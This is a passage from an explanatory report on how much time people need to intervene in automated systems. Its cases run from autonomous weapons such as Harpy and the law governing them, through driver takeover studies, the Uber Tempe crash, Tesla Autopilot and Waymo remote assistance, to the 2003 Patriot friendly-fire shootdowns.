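Here r is the average number of changes per hour, and t is the age of the information, in hours, when the weapon strikes. If the facts change once every ten hours on average, r is 0.1. If the information is current at launch, the chance of a change is about 1 in 3,000 after 12 seconds and 18% after two hours. After a month, a change is practically certain.

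If the information was already three hours old at launch, the chance rises to 26% for the missile and 39% for a munition that has searched for two hours. Old information can therefore matter more than the gap, and it also affects weapons that people can recall. But people can use fresh information that arrives during the flight only if they can still reach the weapon.

The model is crude, since real changes often come at predictable times, such as when a market opens. It also leaves out what the weapon senses. Harpy won't attack a radar that has switched off, so it can respond to that change without human help, but it can't detect from a radar signal that a school bus has parked alongside.

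### How much intervention the law requires

In *Minimum levels of human intervention in autonomous attacks* (2022), the lawyer Tim McFarland asks how much a person must be able to intervene in an autonomous attack. He notes that no treaty on armed conflict mentions autonomous weapons or states how much intervention they need, but the treaties do give duties to people. Those who plan or decide on an attack must take precautions to limit harm to civilians, and those who carry it out must take constant care. McFarland concludes that these people must remain able to meet their duties in practice, which requires enough information about the attack and enough influence over the weapon to respond when circumstances change.

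He does not think this requires a person to be able to intervene at every moment. Armed forces already use missiles that nobody can steer in flight, and leave mines unsupervised for long periods. A more capable weapon might reduce both the need and the opportunity for people to intervene without making an unlawful result more likely.

McFarland therefore proposes treating the requirement as risk management. The person responsible watches for developments that would raise the risk of a violation to an unacceptable level, and responds to them. For a weapon that nobody can reach after launch, most of this work has to happen beforehand. Harpy's crew might ask:

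- how likely the weapon is to meet something that its designers did not plan for
- what it would hit in that case
- how much damage it could do before it stopped.

McFarland uses the term runaway failure for cases in which a weapon malfunctions and nobody can intervene. Suppose a wrong entry in Harpy's list of signals matches the radar of a civilian airport. One Harpy can make this mistake only once, because it destroys itself. If the crew launches twenty with the same list, all twenty may attack airport radars, and a crew that discovers the error after the first strike cannot stop the other nineteen. If each aircraft had a human crew, one mistaken attack would not usually lead to nineteen more, because the other crews could hear about it and turn back.

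The test is flexible enough to cover both a missile and a minefield, but it does not specify what risk is acceptable, so two commanders could apply it in good faith to the same Harpy launch and reach opposite answers. Mines are also a weaker precedent for long gaps between human interventions than they first appear. States used them for a long time under the general rules, but the results were bad enough that states negotiated special limits, and most have now banned anti-personnel mines.

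Attackers have a duty to cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not a military one, but they can't do this without a link to the weapon. If the duty covers only what is feasible at that moment, a military could escape it by buying weapons without a link. A better reading is that people who choose such a weapon must be confident before launch that they won't need to cancel.

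Boulanin and colleagues similarly treat the attack as starting when someone activates the weapon, because from then on it endangers anything in its area that matches its target description. The people who launch Harpy would therefore have to consider everything that might happen during its search. Other lawyers think the attack starts only when the weapon detects or selects a target, which could be hours after the last human decision.

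### Limits on time, area and targets

Boulanin and colleagues recommend three kinds of control measure. Users can restrict the weapon, for example by limiting how long it operates, where, and against what. They can control its surroundings, for example by keeping civilians out. They can also supervise the weapon and intervene when necessary. Users cannot supervise a weapon that nobody can reach, so the first two kinds of measure have to compensate. Some theorists regard such advance limits as a form of control in their own right.

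A time limit keeps information from getting too old. In the model above, cutting the search from two hours to 30 minutes reduces the chance of a change from 18% to about 5%. An area limit reduces the number of people and objects that the weapon might encounter. Halving the radius of a circular search area reduces its area by three quarters.

Limiting the types of target a weapon can attack makes it less likely that a target's status will change after launch. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) contrasts tanks, warships and military radars with a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a while and then returns to civilian use. The ICRC wants to restrict autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature and to ban their use against people. Harpy's usual targets would fit this restriction, but it would do little to protect people near them,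 because a military radar can still move next to a hospital.

Experts at the 2019 workshop behind Boulanin and colleagues' study disagreed about whether better technology could replace these measures. Some thought a sophisticated enough weapon would need less human control during an attack. Others thought the law requires people to make the value judgements, such as how much civilian harm is excessive, however good the weapon becomes. Both groups accepted the three kinds of measure as a minimum.

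States have agreed on time limits for some mines. A treaty of 1907 forbids drifting contact mines unless they become harmless within an hour after the person who laid them loses control of them. A CCW protocol of 1996 covers anti-personnel mines that aircraft or artillery scatter. At least 90% must destroy themselves within 30 days, and no more than one in a thousand may still work after 120 days. Both rules allow people to lose control of the weapon but limit how long it stays dangerous afterwards.

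### Where the treaty talks stand

No treaty yet sets a time limit for autonomous weapons in general or requires that people be able to stop them. The CCW expert group has discussed both ideas. The group concluded in its 2023 report that states should limit the weapons' targets and the duration and scope of their operations, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*.

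The group's draft of December 2025, the *Rolling text* (2025), went into more detail. It says states should make sure that the people responsible can anticipate and control a weapon's effects, for example through limits on duration, area, types of target and the number of attacks the weapon can make by itself. It gives no figures for these limits. It also says that people should be able to deactivate the weapon in time "and/or" that the weapon should have a mechanism to destroy or disable itself. A Harpy with a timer could satisfy this wording even if nobody could recall it.

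In 2025, the chair asked whether people could exercise the necessary judgement and control indirectly, for instance before the weapon selects a target, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*. If they can't, nobody could lawfully use a weapon like Harpy.

The group adopted its final report in September 2026, after several late changes. Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) welcomes the report's statement that compliance with the law requires human control and judgement. But the final version leaves out earlier references to design and development, and to the predictability and reliability of the weapons. Both omissions matter for weapons that nobody can recall, because designers decide whether a weapon has a communications link, and without one, a commander depends entirely on predicting what the weapon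 will do.

Pakistan's delegate had made much the same argument about predictability earlier that week. In the transcripts of the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), he says that people can judge a weapon's expected effects only if they can anticipate its behaviour. Russia's delegate had spoken before him and objected that it was unclear what terms such as predictability meant or how states would apply them. Russia offered to help define the terms, which would have been more useful than dropping them.

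Governments also differ on what human control requires. Türkiye accepted the report on the understanding that it does not call for constant direct control in every phase of a weapon's use, according to the United Nations transcript. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* records that, a week later, Russia supported human control but wanted each state to choose its form. Austria called for a binding protocol and regretted that important paragraphs had been deleted.

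The CCW's review conference ended on 21 November 2026 by giving experts two years to develop an international instrument. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026) reports that they will also recommend whether it should be legally binding. The UN secretary-general had wanted a binding treaty by the end of 2026, and 163 states had called for negotiations in a General Assembly committee the month before the conference. The United States had proposed five years of talks on optional guidelines, according to KPBS's *Killer robots* (2026). Limits on duration and rules on the ability to intervene therefore remain proposals.

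### What US policy requires

The main US policy on autonomous weapons, Defense Department Directive 3000.09, requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The 2023 version does not require that they be able to recall a weapon. A weapon must complete its attack within a time and area that match its users' intentions. If it can't, it must end the attack or get further input from an operator. The directive sets no maximum time, so a search of several hours is acceptable if the commander intended it.

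The directive treats a fire-and-forget missile as semi-autonomous if an operator has chosen the target and the procedures for using the missile make it likely that the missile will find only that target. A weapon that chooses targets by itself, as Harpy does, counts as autonomous. Senior officials normally have to approve such a weapon before development and again before the armed forces receive it. The directive does not apply to mines, which go the longest of the three without human intervention.

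### Whether to accept the gap

Supporters of these weapons can point out that keeping a link to a weapon has drawbacks. A Sparrow pilot could call off an attack but, to complete one, had to stay in danger until the missile hit. An enemy can jam a radio link or use its signals to locate the people at the other end. Older weapons, such as artillery shells, cannot be recalled either. A shell will hit the spot its crew aimed at even if a family has just walked there, whereas Harpy at least attacks only something that transmits like a radar. A rule against all weapons that cannot be recalled would ban ordinary shells but allow a drone whose operator could stop it but had stopped paying attention. If McFarland is right that some autonomous weapons need less intervention, it makes more sense to compare how often each weapon harms civilians than whether it can be recalled.

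This argument is good for the missile but weaker for Harpy. A shell usually lands within a minute or two, which leaves little time for anyone to learn that the attack is a mistake. Suppose a crew launches Harpy at noon and a ceasefire begins at one o'clock, while it is still flying. Everyone from the crew to the head of government may know that the attack should stop, but none of them can stop it. Greater accuracy would not help, because Harpy could work perfectly and still destroy a radar that nobody wants destroyed any more.

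The ICRC also objects on ethical grounds. Its legal adviser Georgia Hinds told KPBS that an algorithm should not determine who lives or dies, and that better technology can't fix this. Her objection concerns how a weapon selects its victims, so it would apply equally to a weapon that could be recalled but wasn't. It applies much less to the missile, because the pilot has chosen the target.

A long gap between human interventions is easiest to justify where little can change, such as in an attack on warships in open sea that civilian ships avoid. In a town, a commander can rarely be sure that conditions will stay the same for several hours. The risk of jamming does not fully justify leaving out a recall link, because a munition could be designed to continue its mission if it loses contact but respond to any recall signal it receives. A receive-only radio would not reveal the munition's position,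 although the enemy might try to forge the signal.

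## Automated cars: how many seconds a driver needs to take over

The driver of an automated car can turn the wheel or press the brake at any moment, so there is no intervention gap like the one after a missile launch. But a driver who has been reading a newspaper first has to work out what is happening on the road, and by then it may be too late. Researchers have timed drivers' responses in well over a hundred experiments, so human response time is better documented for cars than for most other robots.

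### Partial and conditional automation

Car makers use a scale of driving automation from the engineering body SAE International. At level 2, partial automation, the car steers and controls its speed, but the driver must watch the road and be ready to intervene. At level 3, conditional automation, the car also monitors the road. The driver may read or watch a film, but must take over when the car issues a takeover request, usually a sound and a symbol on the dashboard. The time budget is the time from the request until the car reaches something it can't handle, such as an obstacle or a stretch of road without lane markings.

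In research on driving, the loop has a psychological meaning:

- Drivers are in the loop if they physically control the car and follow what is happening around it.
- They are on the loop if the car drives itself but they still follow what is happening.
- They are out of the loop if they stop following it, even if their hands are on the wheel.

These are matters of degree. A driver absorbed in a film can still stop the car but is out of the loop in this sense.

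Automation makes it easier for drivers to lose track of the road. Drivers who steer by hand have to look ahead to stay in their lane, and they see and feel how the car responds to each turn of the wheel. When the car steers itself and they only supervise, they can usually look away for a minute without anything going wrong.

### A warning of five or seven seconds

For *Take over!* (2013), Gold, Damböck and colleagues put 32 BMW employees in a driving simulator that moved like a real car. The car drove itself along a three-lane motorway at up to 120 km/h while they did a visual search task on a screen. The researchers had told them that the system was flawless and needed no monitoring unless it asked for help. After about 15 minutes, the vehicle in front swerved and revealed a crash blocking the lane. The car asked the driver to take over at that moment, either 5 or 7 seconds before it would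 hit the wreck. A separate group drove the same route by hand, without a warning sound.

With 5 seconds' warning, drivers began to brake after 2.1 seconds on average and to steer after 2.3. With 7 seconds, they began to brake after 3.1 seconds and to steer after 3.7. The drivers with less time reacted worse, braking more often and in some cases swerving onto the hard shoulder or stopping completely when they could have changed lanes. In both groups, most drivers who changed lanes did not look over their shoulder first, so they could have hit a car in their blind spot.

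Braking takes up part of the time budget. At 120 km/h, a car braking at 8 metres per second squared needs about 69 metres to stop, a distance it would cover in 2.1 seconds without braking. Drivers therefore had about 2.9 seconds to start braking after a 5-second warning and about 4.9 after a 7-second warning. The average driver who braked had 0.9 seconds to spare with the shorter warning and 1.8 with the longer one, so drivers given two more seconds took about one second longer to start braking.

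Even with 7 seconds' warning, drivers who took over from automation in Gold and colleagues' study braked and swerved about three times as hard as people who had been driving by hand all along (5.7 against 1.8 metres per second squared). The groups were small, however, with 28 automated drives and 13 manual ones left after exclusions.

### Why takeover times vary so much

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined the results of 129 experiments, which had 4,556 participants in total. The experiments yielded 520 average takeover times, one for each group and condition. These averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with a mean of 2.72 seconds.

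The longest average takeover time came from an experiment in which the car counted down from 60 seconds. The drivers could have reacted faster, but they used the time to put things away, adjust their seats and check their mirrors. Takeover time therefore reflects how quickly people think they need to act as well as how quickly they can.

Some conditions had large effects when researchers changed one thing at a time:

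| Change | Effect on average takeover time |
|---|---|
| A longer time budget | 1.35 s slower |
| Holding a phone or tablet | 1.33 s slower |
| Having taken over once before in the experiment | 1.00 s faster |
| A warning sound instead of only a visual signal | 1.41 s faster |

The last figure comes from only a few experiments. Zhang and colleagues found no consistent effect of age, perhaps because older drivers take over promptly even when they don't have to.

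Practice is one reason to distrust the average takeover times. Most of the experiments tested people several times, and a driver who has just had one takeover request expects another, unlike someone whose last request was three months ago. Nearly all the experiments also took place in simulators, where a crash hurts nobody, and the averages leave out people who never reacted.

Drivers take longer to resume control when they are not under time pressure, and their times vary more. In *Take-over time in highly automated vehicles*, Eriksson and Stanton (2017) asked 26 drivers who had been reading a newspaper or monitoring the system to resume control in non-urgent situations. EE World reports that they took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds. At 100 km/h, a car travels 53 metres in 1.9 seconds and 714 metres in 25.7 seconds. In *Rolling out the red (and green) carpet*, Eriksson, Petermeijer and colleagues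 report that drivers typically take 2.1 to 3.5 seconds longer without time pressure, depending on what they were doing.

The University of Southampton's *'Takeover time' in driverless cars crucial to safety* (2017) concludes that designers should plan for the whole range of drivers, not only the average. In a made-up example, drivers have 6 seconds to take over and need 3 seconds on average. Takeover times usually cluster at the short end with a long tail of slow responses, which a lognormal curve describes fairly well. On such a curve, raising the standard deviation from 1 second to 2 raises the share of drivers who are too late from about 1% to about 7%, even though the average stays the same.

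An experiment with a few dozen people can't measure the very slowest takeovers, when a driver has fallen asleep. Zhang and colleagues warn that their results can't establish what time budget is safe. The same caution applies to using these figures to set a minimum time for people who supervise weapons.

### Understanding the road takes longer than reaching the wheel

A driver can have both hands on the wheel and still not know about the lorry in the next lane, so Lu, Coster and de Winter measured understanding separately from action in *How much time do drivers need to obtain situation awareness?* (2017). They showed 34 people animated scenes of a three-lane road with four or six other cars, as seen from the driver's seat, for 1 to 20 seconds. After each scene, participants placed the cars on a map and marked whether each was slower than their own car, faster or going at the same speed.

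Participants judged the number of cars about as accurately after 7 seconds as after 20, and the cars' positions about as accurately after 12. Their judgements of speed were still improving at 20 seconds. This order makes sense, because people have to find a car before they can watch how it moves. But a driver who wants to change lanes has to judge speed to know whether the car behind is catching up.

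Participants who felt they had too little time did not place the cars significantly worse than the others, so their impressions were a poor guide to how well they did. A driver who feels ready to take over may therefore be mistaken, much as surgeons can lose precision through a delay they don't notice.

Participants did not have to drive or decide anything while they watched, so the experiment probably understates the problem in that respect. But they had to remember every car, which probably overstates it, since a real driver can often ignore a distant car behind. Lu, Happee and de Winter later estimated that visually distracted drivers need about 7 seconds to regain situation awareness.

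Experiments on hidden hazards, such as a pedestrian who might step out from behind a parked van, give a similar figure. In *Minimum time to situation awareness in scenarios involving transfer of control* (2016), drivers did another task for more than a minute without looking at the road. They then resumed control 4, 6, 8 or 12 seconds before reaching a place where a hazard might appear. People who had been driving throughout spotted nearly 40% more hazards than those given 4 seconds. According to Lu and colleagues, drivers needed at least 8 seconds to do as well as those who had been driving throughout.

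Lu and colleagues also collect times from other simulator experiments. Together with their own results, these give a rough order in which a driver recovers:

| What the driver has regained | Time |
|---|---|
| Eyes leave the other task | 0.5 s |
| Hands touch the wheel | 1.5 s |
| First look in a mirror | 3 s |
| Number and positions of nearby cars | 7 to 12 s |
| Ability to spot hidden hazards | At least 8 s |
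| Relative speeds of nearby cars | 20 s or more |
| Fully steady control of the car | Up to 20 or 40 s |

The times come from different experiments, so perhaps no single driver went through all these stages at these times. Still, a car that treats a hand on the wheel as proof that the driver has taken over could be 5 to 10 seconds too early. In an emergency, a driver may not need to know everything on this list, because braking for a wreck straight ahead requires much less understanding than swerving into the next lane.

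### Tempe, 2018

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an automated Uber test car hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An employee sat in the driver's seat to supervise the car and intervene in an emergency. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the crash from the car's records in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

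| Time before impact | The driving system | The operator |
|---|---|---|
| About 6 s | Drives at 71 km/h | Looks down towards her phone |
| 5.6 s | Detects the pedestrian and classifies her as a vehicle | Still looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.5 s | Switches between "vehicle", "other" and "bicycle" | Still looking down |
| 1.5 s | Plans to steer around her | Still looking down |
| 1.2 s | Registers an emergency and suppresses braking, without an alert | Still looking down |
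| About 1 s | Continues to suppress braking | Looks up |
| 0.2 s | Sounds an alert and starts to slow gently | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 s | Disengages as the operator steers | Turns the wheel at 63 km/h |

The operator braked 0.7 seconds after the impact.

The system detected the pedestrian early enough but did not predict that she would walk into the car's path. Each time it changed her classification, it discarded her earlier positions, so it could not predict her path from them. It could predict that someone would cross outside a crosswalk only if it had consistently classified them as a pedestrian, which it never did with her.

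When the system finally registered the emergency, it waited one second before acting. Uber had designed this pause because false alarms could make the car brake violently. During the pause, the system could check the hazard and the operator could take over. If the system's permitted braking could still prevent a collision after that second, it would brake. If not, it would sound an alert and slow gently rather than brake hard to soften the impact. Uber relied on the operator to brake hard, but the system did not alert her when the pause began.

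The car was about 107 metres away when it detected the pedestrian. Police estimated that it could brake at about 9 metres per second squared, enough to stop it within about 22 metres. An operator alerted at the moment of detection would therefore have had a little over 4 seconds to start braking and still stop in time. An operator watching a dark road might have seen her later than the sensors did, but the NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

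When braking was suppressed, the car was about 22 metres away, and full braking could only just have stopped it in time. One second later it was less than 4 metres away. The operator began to steer 0.18 seconds after the alert, too soon to have been reacting to it. She was probably reacting to what she had seen since looking up about a second earlier. That is not a slow reaction, but it came too late because she had been looking down.

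In terms of actual control, the operator could have stopped the car at any time, and the window was long enough for someone on the loop. The NTSB gave her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause, because her phone had distracted her throughout the trip. It also named Uber's poor oversight and weak precautions as contributing causes. The company had:

- removed the second employee who used to ride in each car
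- rarely checked the video that showed what operators were doing
- switched off the emergency braking that Volvo had built into the car, to avoid possible radar interference.

Uber's test cars had driven this route about 50,000 times. The NTSB describes long distraction as a typical effect of automation complacency, in which people stop checking a machine that nearly always works. An operator who fails to watch such a car makes a serious mistake, but a company that relies on constant attention should expect that mistake and plan for it. After the crash, Uber put a second operator back in each car, monitored operators' attention in real time, kept Volvo's braking system on and let its own system brake hard to soften a collision. The operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation, while Uber faced no criminal charges.

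### Handing over control less than a second before impact

Tesla's Autopilot is a level 2 system, so its drivers are supposed to watch the road all the time. In June 2022 the US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), described 16 crashes in which Teslas using Autopilot hit stationary emergency or road-maintenance vehicles. On average, Autopilot gave up control less than one second before the first impact.

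After such a crash, it can be correctly recorded that Autopilot was off and the human was driving when the car hit the fire engine. But at 100 km/h, a car covers at most 28 metres in that last second and needs about 48 metres to stop. A driver who first learned of the danger when Autopilot switched off would barely have had time to touch the brake. Autopilot had formally handed over control, but too late for the driver to prevent the crash by braking.

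The regulator's finding does not show that Tesla designed Autopilot to switch off so that it would not count as active in a crash, as some critics suspected. A driving system may switch off because it can't handle a situation. Switching off just before a crash would not have hidden Autopilot's use from the regulator either, since US rules require companies to report serious crashes if the system was in use at any time in the previous 30 seconds.

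The drivers could also have acted before the late handover. In crashes with video, NHTSA found that the emergency scene would have been visible for about 8 seconds on average before impact. In 11 crashes with more detailed data, no driver took evasive action between 5 and 2 seconds before impact, although most had satisfied the car's check for hands on the wheel. Drivers had enough time to avoid the collision if they were on the loop, supervising the car, but not if they were out of the loop and waiting for it to warn them.

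A useful record of who was in control would therefore include the state of the system at impact, the times of the last handover and the first warning, and, if possible, where the driver was looking.

### What UN Regulation 157 requires

United Nations Regulation 157 sets rules for cars that keep their lane by themselves on motorways and similar roads while the driver does something else. Many countries apply it, including Japan and the members of the European Union, but the United States does not. It took effect in 2021 for speeds up to 60 km/h, and an amendment later raised the limit to 130 km/h.

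An automated car has to issue a takeover request early enough for the driver to take control safely. It can schedule the request well in advance for a planned event, such as a motorway exit, the example Tan and Zhang give in *The Relationship Between Takeover Request Lead Time and Drivers' Situation Awareness*. For an unplanned event, such as heavy rain, the car has to issue the request as soon as it detects the problem.

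The sequence then runs as follows:

1. The car issues the request and keeps driving.
2. If the driver has not responded after 4 seconds at the latest, it makes the warning more insistent.
3. If the driver still has not responded, it begins a minimum risk manoeuvre, normally no sooner than 10 seconds after the request. It switches on the hazard lights and slows to a stop, normally braking at no more than 4 metres per second squared.

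At 130 km/h, a car that held its speed for 10 seconds would travel 361 metres. Slowing to a stop at the permitted rate would take another 9 seconds and 163 metres. The car therefore has to be able to drive itself for about 19 seconds and half a kilometre after signalling the driver to take over. If it has a severe fault, it may begin stopping immediately.

Ten seconds is long enough for most drivers to grip the wheel and for many to work out where the other cars are, but it is too short for the slowest drivers in Eriksson and Stanton's study. This matters less than it would have in Tempe, because the car has to brake or swerve by itself if a collision is imminent, even during the 10 seconds. The car also has to check that the driver is belted in and awake enough to respond.

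A car that stops in a motorway lane is still in danger from the traffic behind it, unlike a rover that stops on Mars. The rules now allow cars to change lanes while stopping, which can help if there is a hard shoulder. Another weakness is that a startled driver can end the transition early by taking the wheel after two seconds. The car can detect where the driver is looking, but not whether the driver has understood the traffic.

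### Remote assistance for driverless taxis

Driverless taxis have nobody on board to take over, so their operators employ people who can help from a distance. Some companies use full teleoperation. At Vay, for example, drivers in an office steer empty rental cars to customers in Las Vegas. Waymo, the largest US operator of driverless taxis, relies mainly on remote assistance. If the car's software can't reliably work out how to get past a closed lane, it sends video and a question to a remote assistant, who can answer or suggest a path. The software determines whether the suggestion is safe and does the steering and braking.

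Waymo told US Senator Edward Markey in a February 2026 letter that the typical one-way delay was about 150 ms for remote assistants in the United States and 250 ms for those abroad, some of whom work in the Philippines. About 70 assistants were on duty at any time for roughly 3,000 cars, so they weren't watching every car continuously.

With a delay of 250 ms each way, a car at 50 km/h would travel 7 metres between sending a picture and receiving a reply, even if the remote assistant answered instantly. That would make remote steering difficult in traffic, but the time needed to understand the scene is a bigger obstacle. If an assistant needs 7 seconds just to register how many cars are nearby, as Lu and colleagues' participants did, the car will have travelled almost 100 metres. An assistant who hasn't been watching can't prevent a collision that is two seconds away. The car has to do that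 itself, and assistants are useful mainly for problems that can wait.

When a stationary car is waiting for an answer, the human assistant is in the loop for that decision, but no human is in or on the loop for anything else. Mars rovers work in a similar way, with people choosing waypoints and the rover avoiding rocks, but a taxi that waits too long blocks the street.

On 20 December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco switched off many traffic lights. Waymo's cars can treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes send a request to a human assistant to confirm this. So many cars sent requests at once that a backlog built up, and some cars stood at junctions and held up traffic. Waymo said its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. The cars that got stuck were mostly waiting for a person to become free, and the radio link caused only a small part of their delay.

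Assistants can also answer in time but be wrong. In Austin in January 2026, a Waymo car stopped near a school bus and sent an assistant a query about whether the bus's warning signals were on. According to the preliminary findings of US investigators, the assistant answered no, although the signals were on, and the car drove past. Because the car was stopped, the assistant could have taken several more seconds to look.

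## Patriot air defence in 2003 and the proposed five-second minimum

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, soldiers operating Patriot, an American air defence system, made a wrong decision even though they had time to spare, as the remote assistant in Austin did. A Patriot battery has a radar, a control station with a small crew, and launchers whose missiles can destroy aircraft and other missiles. Within two weeks, Patriot missiles hit two friendly aircraft and killed three people. In 2026 a US advocacy group cited these cases to support a law that would give people at least five seconds to review a machine's recommendation to use lethal force.

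### Semi-automatic and automatic modes

Patriot has two firing modes. In semi-automatic mode, the computer identifies and ranks threats, and the crew decides whether to fire. In automatic mode, the system fires at any threat that meets set criteria unless someone stops it, according to *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a study from Georgetown University's CSET. The crew is therefore in the loop in semi-automatic mode and on the loop in automatic mode. In both modes, the crew can also abort a missile in flight, whereas with Harpy the launch is the last human decision.

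*Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) reports that Patriot's engineers adapted its automatic mode from Safeguard, a system for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Hawley, a psychologist who began studying Patriot for the US Army in the late 1970s, learned this from one of the engineers. Almost anything that Safeguard detected at that height would have been an enemy warhead. Patriot watches lower airspace, where friendly aircraft also fly, so it has many more chances to misidentify what it detects. The automatic mode also gives operators few opportunities to influence an engagement once it is under way.

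When the Army first fielded Patriot in 1984, its guidance told crews not to use the automatic mode. In the 1991 Gulf War, crews used that mode against Iraqi ballistic missiles, which arrive too fast for a person to manage each step. The guidance changed after the war, and by 2002, according to CSET, it made automatic mode the default.

### The Tornado

In the early hours of 23 March 2003, local time, a Royal Air Force Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarizes the official British inquiry into what happened next:

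1. Patriot's computer classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The symbol on the crew's screen showed it coming straight at them.
2. The system sent the Tornado a coded radio signal that friendly aircraft answer automatically. It received no reply.
3. The crew had about one minute to decide whether to fire.
4. The crew launched a missile in self-defence, as its rules allowed. The missile killed the pilot and the navigator.

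The Patriot's computer recognized missiles partly by how they flew. Its criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, and a Tornado descending to land happened to fit them. The inquiry concluded that the criteria should have been much narrower and based on the weapons Iraq was known to have.

The missing reply had two causes. The Tornado's transponder had a fault, probably in its power supply, which the cockpit instruments did not show. Coalition aircraft also used a simpler, unencrypted code called Mode 1, but nobody had loaded the codes into the battery's equipment.

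The crew had a minute to decide and few good ways to check the computer's classification. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. The crew also lacked headquarters' wider picture of the airspace, which would have made it more likely to recognize the Tornado as friendly. It could have waited, and the inquiry found that the computer would then probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

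The crew had a minute, more than twice as long as the slowest driver in Eriksson and Stanton's experiment took to resume control of a car. The crew did not use that time to question the computer, because its training had taught it to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. It had practised recognizing general types of threat, but not false alarms.

Patriot was probably in semi-automatic mode when it shot down the Tornado. CSET notes that in some of the 2003 incidents, a person using that mode confirmed an engagement against a wrongly identified target, and Hawley's account of the second shooting describes an automatic launch. If Patriot was in semi-automatic mode, the Tornado's crew died even though a human was in the loop.

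### The Navy aircraft

After Patriot shot down the Tornado, commanders wanted another check before the system fired. They left the software unchanged and kept the system in automatic mode, but put the launchers on standby so that it could not fire until someone decided to make a launcher ready.

On 2 April, electromagnetic interference made the radar show a ballistic missile that did not exist. The officer directing the batteries ordered them to bring their launchers to ready. Hawley thinks the officer meant only to prepare, and either did not know or forgot that the batteries were in automatic mode. The first available launcher fired at once. The interceptor switched on its own seeker near the false missile's expected position, detected a US Navy F-18 instead, and killed the pilot.

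The officer could still have aborted the interceptor in flight. An Army board recommended reprimanding him for not doing so, because it judged that he had enough evidence. Hawley considers this unfair, because the board already knew the outcome. Either way, the officer could hardly have used the time before launch to reconsider, because he did not realize he was giving the order to fire.

The Air Force then barred Patriot units from firing without its specific approval, even in self-defence. Hawley points out that ballistic missiles often arrive too fast for units to request approval, so the rule in effect took Patriot out of the war. Luckily, Iraq fired no more ballistic missiles.

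### Lack of time and the other causes

Caplin (2004), the junior defence minister who presented the British findings to Parliament, said that no single cause was to blame for the loss of the Tornado. The inquiry directly addressed whether more time would have removed the first cause below. For the other causes, the answers are inferences from its account.

| Cause | Would more time have helped? |
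|---|---|
| The computer's criteria for a missile were too broad | Probably, because the Tornado would have stopped matching them |
| The Tornado's transponder did not reply | No |
| The battery lacked the Mode 1 codes | Only if the crew could have obtained them |
| The battery had no direct link to headquarters | Somewhat, by allowing a call through the other battery |
| Training encouraged the crew to fire early | Only if something made the crew use the time |
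| Planners ignored the Patriot batteries when they set the return route | No |

Extra time would have helped the crew mainly because the evidence on the screen could have changed, and less because they could have thought harder about what was already there.

The crew also had less reason to trust the computer than they realised. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US defence secretary, found that the encrypted identification system had performed very poorly, as it had in many exercises, so a missing reply was weak evidence of an enemy. The board also counted about 41,000 coalition flights during the 30 days of fighting, while Patriot engaged nine ballistic missiles.

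A system that rarely misidentifies aircraft can still be wrong in a large share of the cases where it fires. Patriot shot down about one friendly aircraft for every 20,000 flights, but enemy missiles were so scarce that these two mistakes made up 18% of the 11 engagements by US units. The other nine were against ballistic missiles, so the Tornado was the only "anti-radiation missile" that a US Patriot unit engaged.

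The Army had warnings about this weakness. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) reports that a series of tests had shown the computer misclassifying aircraft and missiles, but that this information did not reach operators' training. The Army also tended to put inexperienced people in key positions and train them with drills that rewarded following a routine. According to an Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), officers had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years, and some of the skills they needed to track aircraft had "atrophied".

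Automation bias is psychologists' term for excessive trust in a machine's recommendations. Hawley warns against blaming it on the operators alone, since they did what the Army had trained them to do. The general who asked for his investigation described their work as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". An operator, like a driver looking up from a newspaper, needs part of that minute to work out what is going on.

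The Army later added more oversight of firing decisions and taught operators to question the computer's classifications. But Hawley wrote in 2017 that similar mistakes still occurred in tests, particularly when operators faced a situation they had not practised. He considers an automated system with a poorly trained crew to be fully automated in practice, whatever mode it is in.

### Defences faster than any human response

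Some defensive systems leave even a well-trained operator no time to intervene. Trophy and Iron Fist, for example, protect armoured vehicles by detecting an incoming rocket or missile and destroying it just before it hits. A rocket fired from 100 metres away at 250 metres a second arrives in 400 milliseconds, while drivers in Gold and colleagues' experiment needed about 500 milliseconds just to look up from what they were doing.

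Nobody is in or on the loop for the individual shot, because the intervention window closes before anyone can react. Human control consists of decisions made earlier or later:

- Designers choose what the sensors treat as a threat.
- Commanders decide where to use the system and how close soldiers may walk to the vehicle.
- The crew switches it on when it expects an attack and off when people are nearby.
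- After a false alarm, the crew can switch it off before the next one.

This is much like the control people have over Harpy, except that they can withdraw permission between shots.

The lack of time explains why a person can't approve each shot, but whether automatic fire is acceptable also depends on the harm a false alarm can do. A vehicle's defences usually endanger people close to it, whom the crew may be able to keep away. A false alarm in Patriot can kill the crew of an aircraft many kilometres away, who don't know they are in danger.

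### The five-second proposal

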